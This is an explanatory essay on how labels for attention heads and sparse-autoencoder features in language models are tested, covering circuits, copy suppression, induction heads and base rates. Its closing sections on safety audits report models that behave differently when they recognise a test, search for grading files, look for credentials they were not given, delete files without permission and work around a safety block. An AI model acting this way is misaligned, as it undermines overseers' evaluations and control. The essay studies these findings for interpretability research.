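Together, most of these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues looked beyond attention patterns and tested, for instance, whether the three name movers would copy names in general. If one of these heads attended fully to a name, then over 95% of the time that name would be among the five tokens it raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But the effect of removing some sets of heads differed by up to 3.09 logits between the circuit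 and the full model, so the circuit leaves out something important.

The induction heads already had that label from other work, where they predicted the next word by copying. Here that would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, they keep the attention pattern that defines them, but their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John".

### When both names appear twice

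The algorithm should fail if "Mary was happy" comes between the two halves of the example, because both names then appear twice and discarding repeated names leaves none. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this variant and another in which Mary appears three times (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

GPT-2 small still favoured Mary, but less strongly. Its logit difference fell from 3.48 on the original sentences to 2.12 with one extra mention (odds of about 8 to 1) and 1.23 with two (about 3 to 1). More surprisingly, the original circuit by itself favoured Mary more strongly than the whole model did, with differences of 2.72 with one extra mention and 3.17 with two.

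That was an artefact of the ablation. To test a circuit, researchers ablate every path outside it, including paths from individual words. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the circuit included the path from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads but not the equivalent paths from other words. In the new sentences Mary is repeated too, but the ablation limited these heads to detecting the repetition of John, which always led to the right answer.

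Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on the new sentences. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 new connections for each extra "Mary". They reproduced about 77% of the model's logit difference, somewhat less than the original circuit did on the original sentences.

The heads mostly kept their roles, but the algorithm was wrong as a general description. The label "S-inhibition" was also too narrow. The "S" stands for the subject, John, but these heads can suppress either repeated name, so the researchers call them "inhibition heads". In the full model, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero) attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", while two others still attended mostly to "John". How the model chooses between the names is only partly clear. The model did better when Mary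 came first in the sentence, and one previous token head attended much more to whichever name came first.

Replacing a single word exposed another dependence on the template. Wang and colleagues had found that the inhibition heads use a signal about the first John's position, but not how the model represents that position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the signal mainly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of the layers with induction heads with outputs from sentences that had new names and extra filler text. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting the outputs. When the sentences differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the figure fell to 43%. The label "position" would have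 seemed correct however many sentences from the original templates were tested.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely, which seems an odd thing for a model to learn. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help by making the model's mistakes less confident. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on a large collection of ordinary web text and found a simpler description of what it does.

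Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict another "love", because words often recur. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression. On the indirect-object sentences, the head also lowers the logit of "Mary", although there the copied word happens to be right. The original label was accurate for those sentences but described a special case. The new label also covers some "anti-induction" behaviour that other researchers had found with random repeated tokens. Head 10.7 ranked above every other head in GPT-2 small on measures of both copy suppression and anti-induction.

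To find out how much of the head's behaviour the new label covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They let it use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and let it do nothing but lower those tokens' logits. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed.

D_removed is how much the model's predictions change, on average, when the head's direct effect on them is mean-ablated. D_kept is how much they change when only copy suppression remains. If the head did only copy suppression, D_kept would be zero and the share would be 100%. The share was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head affected most.

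This is one of the best tests of a head label because it measures how exclusively the head performs the role across ordinary text, rather than on a few chosen prompts. It covers the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of the head's influence. It doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly or only a little, and the remaining 23% could be other functions or copy suppression that the definition missed.

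### Compensation after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, but eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, now affected the prediction directly. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the name movers were irrelevant. Before the ablation, only four of the eight backup heads had closely resembled name movers, while two had attended equally to both names and two had mostly copied John.

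Copy suppression causes some of the compensation without any head taking on a new role. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 2 and everything else adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress, so the total falls to 1.5. This drop of 2 understates the name movers' contribution of 4. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads.

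Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in models trained without it.

Silencing a region in the songbirds made it look more important to the song than it was, whereas ablating a head can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model compensate. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Ablating a whole group of similar heads at once helps if researchers have found the whole group.

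### Patching a direction instead of a head

A head's output can carry several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within a model's activations. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this can produce an illusion, in which the patch changes the answer as expected even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the information.

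In a hypothetical example, a component has two outputs. The first is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the answer if it varied, but it is always 0. The component's output is (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John. Patching John's value into Mary's run along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), subtracts 1 from both numbers and gives (0, −1). The answer can then change because the second output is no longer 0. Copying the whole output from John's run would give (−1, 0), which would not change the answer.

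The diagonal combines a number that tracks the name but has no effect with one that has an effect but never tracks the name. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and others in experiments on factual recall.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most people would call good can also meet it. They blamed the cases found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation, but the arithmetic above is not in doubt. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, the researcher should check whether the patch has created a state that the model never enters on its own.

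### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Researchers have claimed a larger role for induction heads than for any other named head. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. This depends on a previous token head, which has recorded at "Potter" that the word before was "Harry". Researchers identify induction heads using a sequence of random tokens that appears twice, because the model can predict the second copy only by copying from the first.

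*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads might account for the majority of in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions. These heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, and ablating them in small models impairs in-context learning. In a model with 13 billion weights, some heads that met the copying definition also took part in translation and a kind of abstract pattern matching. The paper calls the evidence from these heads "only suggestive" about in-context learning in general.

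*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. A function vector is a summary of a task, such as naming a country's capital, that researchers can extract from certain heads. Researchers find these heads by giving the model examples with shuffled answers, inserting a head's average output from correct examples, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely.

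Ablating induction heads made the models worse at learning tasks from ten examples. However, induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads when Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. Ablating function-vector heads still did substantial damage when they left the top induction heads intact.

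The 2022 paper had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Both results can be right because "in-context learning" referred to two different abilities. The label's claim about the role of induction heads holds much better for the ability measured in 2022.

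Induction heads might still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which suggests that models learn the simpler mechanism first and build on it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every token it could predict by copying from an earlier repetition, which was 31.7% of the training tokens. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than a normally trained one. A control model trained with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss learned to copy normally.

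On 34 tasks that can't be solved just by copying, such as translation, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the altered model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so a little induction may still be needed. The main comparison used only one training run for each model.

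*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides induction heads into token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating concept heads damaged its handling of translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not its copying of nonsense. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Results were similar in two other models but less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

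This is much stronger evidence than a single impairment, because each ablation left intact what the other damaged. But the two types of head aren't perfectly distinct, since one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words, as concept heads do.

Even for plain copying, the heads that pass the usual test are only part of the mechanism. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's improvement on repeated random tokens. Ablating the larger group they belong to removed virtually all of the improvement, although the other heads in the group had almost no effect individually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with near-perfect induction patterns in all eight small models it examined. Ablating the top such head in each model clearly impaired copying in three of them, but had a weak or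 non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer, which contains no attention heads, impaired copying at least as much as ablating the head.

### How many heads do only one thing

Kissane and colleagues estimated how many of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are polysemantic. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things.

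They confirmed this for head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. Two of its features suggested that it copies digits, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. Ablating 10.2 damaged performance on both tasks more than ablating any of the other 11 heads in its layer.

The 90% figure is rough because ten features are a small sample of what a head does, and one researcher judged by eye whether they were related. Autoencoders can also divide one function into several features, which would make a head look more polysemantic than it is. A head could also have a second function that doesn't appear in its top ten features. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that ablating a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, which makes it hard to study one of them separately.

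The same features helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem redundant. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 attends to the expected next token after one matching token, while head 5.1 mostly needs two or more. When the researchers shortened the longer matches in real text to one token, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The label "induction head" was correct for both but didn't specify how many matching tokens each needs.

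### The same heads in another task, and other heads for the same task

A head's role can change with the instructions even when the facts in the prompt stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models which of three links (A to B, B to C and A to C) were present. They instructed the models to say either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether A linked directly to C. They then nudged the output of a few chosen heads and measured the effect on later ones. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reversed the sign of its influence on another.

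In two larger models, they also altered an early activation so that the model output the second fact, although the written instruction was still to give the first. The same later heads then responded more to the second fact. A label such as "responds to the link from A to B" would therefore fail when the task changed, much as a rat's odour cell can stop firing in another box. "Responds to whichever link the task requires" might still hold, but the tasks were artificial and the researchers studied only a few heads closely.

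Conversely, different heads can carry out the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, in which algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. Yin and Steinhardt's results show how a label can go out of date as a single model trains. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads would have been labelled induction heads early in training but not at the end.

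A label for an algorithm may therefore hold up longer than a label for a head, but it still needs testing in each new model. McDougall and colleagues found likely copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit in the same model and again found a few heads that directly affected the choice of name, but some of them did not attend to either name.

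## How to write and test a label for a head or feature

The first label for head 10.7, "negative name mover", was accurate for the sentences it was based on, but misleading because nothing in the name limited it to those sentences. Two papers from 2026 propose rules for matching claims about a model's internals to the evidence. Neither is specifically about labels, but together they cover most of what a label should state.

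### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, that is only an association, because something earlier in the model might drive both. An intervention changes the activations and measures how often the model then refuses. If the rate changes, that supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the model has no other mechanism for refusing, or that the effect would carry over to a new way of getting round its safety training. A counterfactual is about a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it had complied with.

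Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. A language model, working under human oversight, rated the method behind each claim and the claim's wording. By these ratings, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure is rough, since seven language models that repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt gave figures from 34% to 66%. The researchers stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were correct.

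Labels are hard to write partly because researchers don't agree on what the usual verbs mean. In one paper, the instructions for raters treat "encodes" as one of the strongest claims a paper can make, but the checklist at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. A label that reports what the researchers did and what happened avoids this problem.

Hu and colleagues set out five principles and warn that the choice of measurement affects all of them. Researchers should treat their choice of unit (a head, a feature or a whole population) as a hypothesis, and check whether a larger or smaller unit explains the behaviour better. They should distinguish information that is present from information the system uses. In human vision, for instance, researchers can decode a picture's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts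 how people categorise the picture. They should also distinguish whether a unit matters from what it does, and what each unit does from how the units depend on each other. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across prompts, training runs and models.

Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to cover all this. They describe a loop in which a researcher whose label fails in a new model may go back and reconsider the choice of unit. Both papers base their rules on past mistakes, and neither tests whether labels written by its rules hold up better than others.

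### A form for a label

The form below combines these proposals. Its entries describe an imaginary feature that someone labelled "chess" after reading its top passages, and all the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One feature in the middle layer of a named model, from a named dictionary, counted as firing whenever its strength is above zero |
| What it responds to | Words about chess; it fires on 90% of them |
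| On which data | A million tokens of general web text, none of it used to write the label |
| How often it fires to other things | On 0.1% of other tokens, often in passages about draughts or royalty |
| What changes when it is altered | Ablating it lowers the logit of the correct next chess term by 0.8, against 0.05 for features that fire equally often |
| What has not been tested | Other languages, computer code, games written in chess notation |

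The second and third entries contain the response claim and its limits, the fourth replaces the exclusivity claim with a rate, and the fifth contains the evidence for a role claim. For an attention head, the data would be a set of prompts, and the entry on altering the head would record what the researchers substituted for its output.

The last entry is the easiest to leave out. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to write down the limits of their claim and the other explanations they have not ruled out. Which explanations they can rule out depends on what varied in the test data. If every passage about chess in the sample is also about a tournament, no analysis of that sample can show whether the feature responds to chess or to tournaments. The researcher would need passages about chess at home and about tennis tournaments.

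### Why the top examples can all be right

A feature that fires on 90% of chess words and only 0.1% of other words can still fire mostly on other words if chess words are rare. Suppose chess words make up one token in 10,000. A million tokens then contain 100 chess words, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 0.1% of the other 999,900 tokens, which is about 1,000. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 firings, or about 8%, are on chess words.

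In general, if the concept makes up a share b of the tokens, and the feature fires on a share r of those and a share f of the rest, then

share of firings on the concept = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The top examples can still all be about chess. If 20 of the 90 chess firings are stronger than any of the 1,000 other firings, the top 20 passages contain no errors.

The figure of 8% is a fact about the feature and the text together. If r and f stay the same and only the text changes, the result can be almost anything:

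| Text | Chess words per million tokens | Firings on chess | Other firings | Share on chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| General web text | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| News about games | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| A chess magazine | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

r and f will also change. Computer code often contains words like "board" and "check", and if these raised f to 1%, the share in the first row would fall from 0.9% to 0.09%. Games in chess notation might lower r. The form therefore gives r and f separately and names the data, so that a reader with other text knows which rates to measure again and can redo the calculation.

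How often the thing a label names really occurs can depend heavily on the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates the activations of its Claude models into sentences. These sentences indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Suppose the method wrongly reports such awareness 0.5% of the time. At most about one in 50 of its reports of awareness on the coding test would then be wrong. If it reported awareness in 0.8% of real conversations, more than half of those reports could be wrong.

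Raising the threshold for a firing can reduce false alarms. If a higher threshold keeps 45 of the 90 chess firings and 10 of the 1,000 others, the share on chess rises to 82%, but the feature now misses 55 of the 100 chess words. Which threshold is better depends on whether a false alarm or a miss is worse, so the label has to include the threshold.

The two kinds of error also need different tests. To estimate how many firings are on chess, a researcher can draw 100 firings at random, whatever their strength, and read them. About eight will be on chess. But reading a random sample of tokens on which the feature did not fire will almost never find the chess words it misses, because only ten of those nearly one million tokens are chess words. The researcher has to find chess words another way, such as by searching for keywords or writing test passages, and then check whether the feature fires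 on them. Chanin and colleagues could discover that the "starts with S" feature did not fire on "short" because they already knew which words start with S.

### Measuring what the unit does

Barez and colleagues propose three scores for the entry on altering the unit. Necessity is the share of its performance on a behaviour that the model loses when researchers ablate the unit. Sufficiency is the share it keeps when they ablate everything else. Specificity is the size of the unit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested.

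Specificity has the same weakness as measures of selectivity, because it depends on the list of things tested. Suppose ablating a head reduces the target behaviour by 2 logits and every other behaviour by 0.1. The specificity is 2/2.4, or 83%, if the list has four other behaviours, but falls to 2/12, or 17%, if it has 100. It seems better to report the separate effects and name the behaviours.

Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing each result with the effect of ablating the same number of random units, and reporting cases where the explanation fails. They complain that papers often show selected examples and leave out such comparisons. For descriptions meant for people, they suggest testing whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the description than without it. If they don't, the description may be easy to read but uninformative. They acknowledge that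 running all their tests would be expensive and that the cut-offs for success would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Models are in many ways much easier to study than brains. Sharkey and colleagues point out that models allow a degree of access and control that is impossible in biology. Researchers can record every unit and run the same prompt twice with a single feature changed, whereas a monkey is never in the same state when it sees the same grasp again.

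This brings interventions close to counterfactuals. If a model complied with a harmful request, researchers can run the same request with the feature altered and see whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, because a claim that the feature was necessary also has to specify what stays fixed. Later heads may compensate for an ablation, so the result can depend on whether the researcher allows or prevents that compensation. But that is a choice about which question to ask, and the researcher can run the test both ways, which nobody can do with a patient.

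In other respects, models are harder to study than brains. Unlike a neuron, which exists before anyone records it, a feature comes from a training method, so even one with a well-fitting label may be missing from the next dictionary.

Models also change faster and more often than brains do. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic writes that individual features' effects on behaviour often changed during the later stages of training. A label tested on one version would need at least a quick check on the next.

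The widest gap is between the inputs tested and the inputs in use. A rat's cells may behave differently in a large space than in a small box. Models add a problem that rats don't, because some users look for unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards, which is roughly a search for inputs where the label fails. And if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, a feature may behave differently in the two.

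### Labelled features in safety assessments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model partway through its later training and looked for the features whose activity had grown most by the end of that training. A language model wrote most of the feature labels, and people wrote a few. In two sets of scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, the feature whose activity grew most had a label written by a person, "Fake or suspicious content". This suggested that the model increasingly treated such scenarios as artificial. If so, it might behave worse in situations it took to be real.

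The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one. In 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave, the unaltered model wrote more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then subtracted each of 14 directions related to fiction, fakery or testing, ten of which were features. Each subtraction made the model mention testing less often, and some led to misbehaviour in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing and caused no misbehaviour.

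The random features are an important control, because any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly. But ten is a small sample. If 26% of all features caused misbehaviour, a random ten would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The researchers also checked whether four of the features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. The features predicted it only slightly better than chance. Steering the features can change the model's behaviour, but the features explain little of why it behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

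Three of Anthropic's conclusions depended on the labels to different degrees:

- The conclusion that the model misbehaved less than its predecessor even under steering hardly depended on them, because it compares measured behaviour (8–9% at worst, against about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4).
- The conclusion that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests did depend on them. If the directions also represented ethical behaviour, subtracting them would cause misbehaviour for a different reason. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out.
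- The observation that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed depended on them entirely. A feature with the wrong label, or one that misses many cases of deception, would produce the same result. Anthropic itself describes these experiments as "far from airtight".

At least one label looks doubtful. In a set of scenarios about financial crimes, the feature that grew most had the handwritten label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Perhaps the feature responds to role play more generally, and the label fits only its strongest examples.

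By April 2026, Anthropic was using labelled features to search through training records. For Claude Mythos Preview, it chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature had fired for a benign reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People read the most worrying remaining groups.

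This design takes base rates into account. Each feature's threshold, set at the top 1%, flags one in 100 ordinary transcripts. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so a flag alone is weak evidence. In one transcript that people read, a "strategic manipulation" feature had fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded. The transcript shows the search, so the finding doesn't depend on the label being right. The pipeline can't show how many similar transcripts went unflagged.

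Steering showed that a label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening and weakening the feature both made this search less likely. Weakening it led the model to do the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it made the model refuse more often on the grounds that the task was unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the sense that it is bad. Steering in only one direction would have shown only half of the feature's role.

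Steering with an emotion direction also had an effect that was hard to predict from the direction's label. Anthropic's earlier tests of its emotion labels had found that the directions were active when characters in a text showed the emotion, and that steering with them changed which activities a model preferred. Yet steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because the model deliberated less.

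To check the features, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe its own activations in words. The two methods share some weaknesses because language models interpret the activations and also wrote many of the feature labels, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details. Comparing the methods was still useful when they disagreed. In one case, features for secrecy and policy violations fired while the model worked around a safety block, but according to the descriptions, it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

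Summaries tend to lose such distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports in its summary that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. A feature that fires during such actions supports the claim that the model represents something about transgression. The word "aware" suggests more than that, and readers who see only the summary can't tell what evidence supports it.

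Researchers at OpenAI have also used features to find the causes of bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier project that compared a model before and after training that had made it misbehave. The project began by selecting the features whose activations differed most. This avoids having to guess the right concept in advance, but a feature can change a great deal without causing the behaviour.

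### The case for short, imperfect labels

Nobody could fill in the whole form for every feature. Feature numbers in the Sonnet 4.5 audit run past a million, and at ten minutes each, a million features would take one person about 80 working years. Most features will have a short label from a language model or no label.

Such a label can be very useful even if most of the feature's firings don't fit it. Only 0.01% of all tokens are about chess, compared with 8% of the tokens on which the chess feature fires. Someone looking for a passage about chess would have to read about 12 passages where the feature fires, instead of 10,000 chosen at random. A deception feature can be useful in the same way, if the people who use it know that the passages where it fires are only candidates.

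Short labels also make tests possible. Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability as a cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, describe what the parts do and test those descriptions as hypotheses. If a description fails, either it or the way of splitting the network needs to change. The name "fusiform face area", for example, was a short, strong claim about what the region does, so other researchers knew what to show people in the scanner to challenge it. A label with many qualifications might have been more accurate but would have suggested fewer experiments.

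According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others went further in 2025 and proposed judging a method only by whether it helps with a practical task that resembles the real goal, not by whether it has found the model's true concepts. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the task is informative only if whatever made the method work there is also present in the real situation. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

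The reply is strongest for rare and dangerous behaviour, where tests may never have included the real situation. For a tool that helps people sort transcripts, the practical view seems good enough, because users will soon notice if the tool stops finding anything interesting.

How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. If a feature is used only to choose which transcripts a person reads first, a wrong label mostly wastes the reader's time. If it is used to block users' requests automatically, the developers should know how often it fires on harmless text of the kind those users write. If a company wants to cite an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that a model is honest, it should first measure how often the feature fires in known cases of deception, including kinds that weren't used to find or label it.
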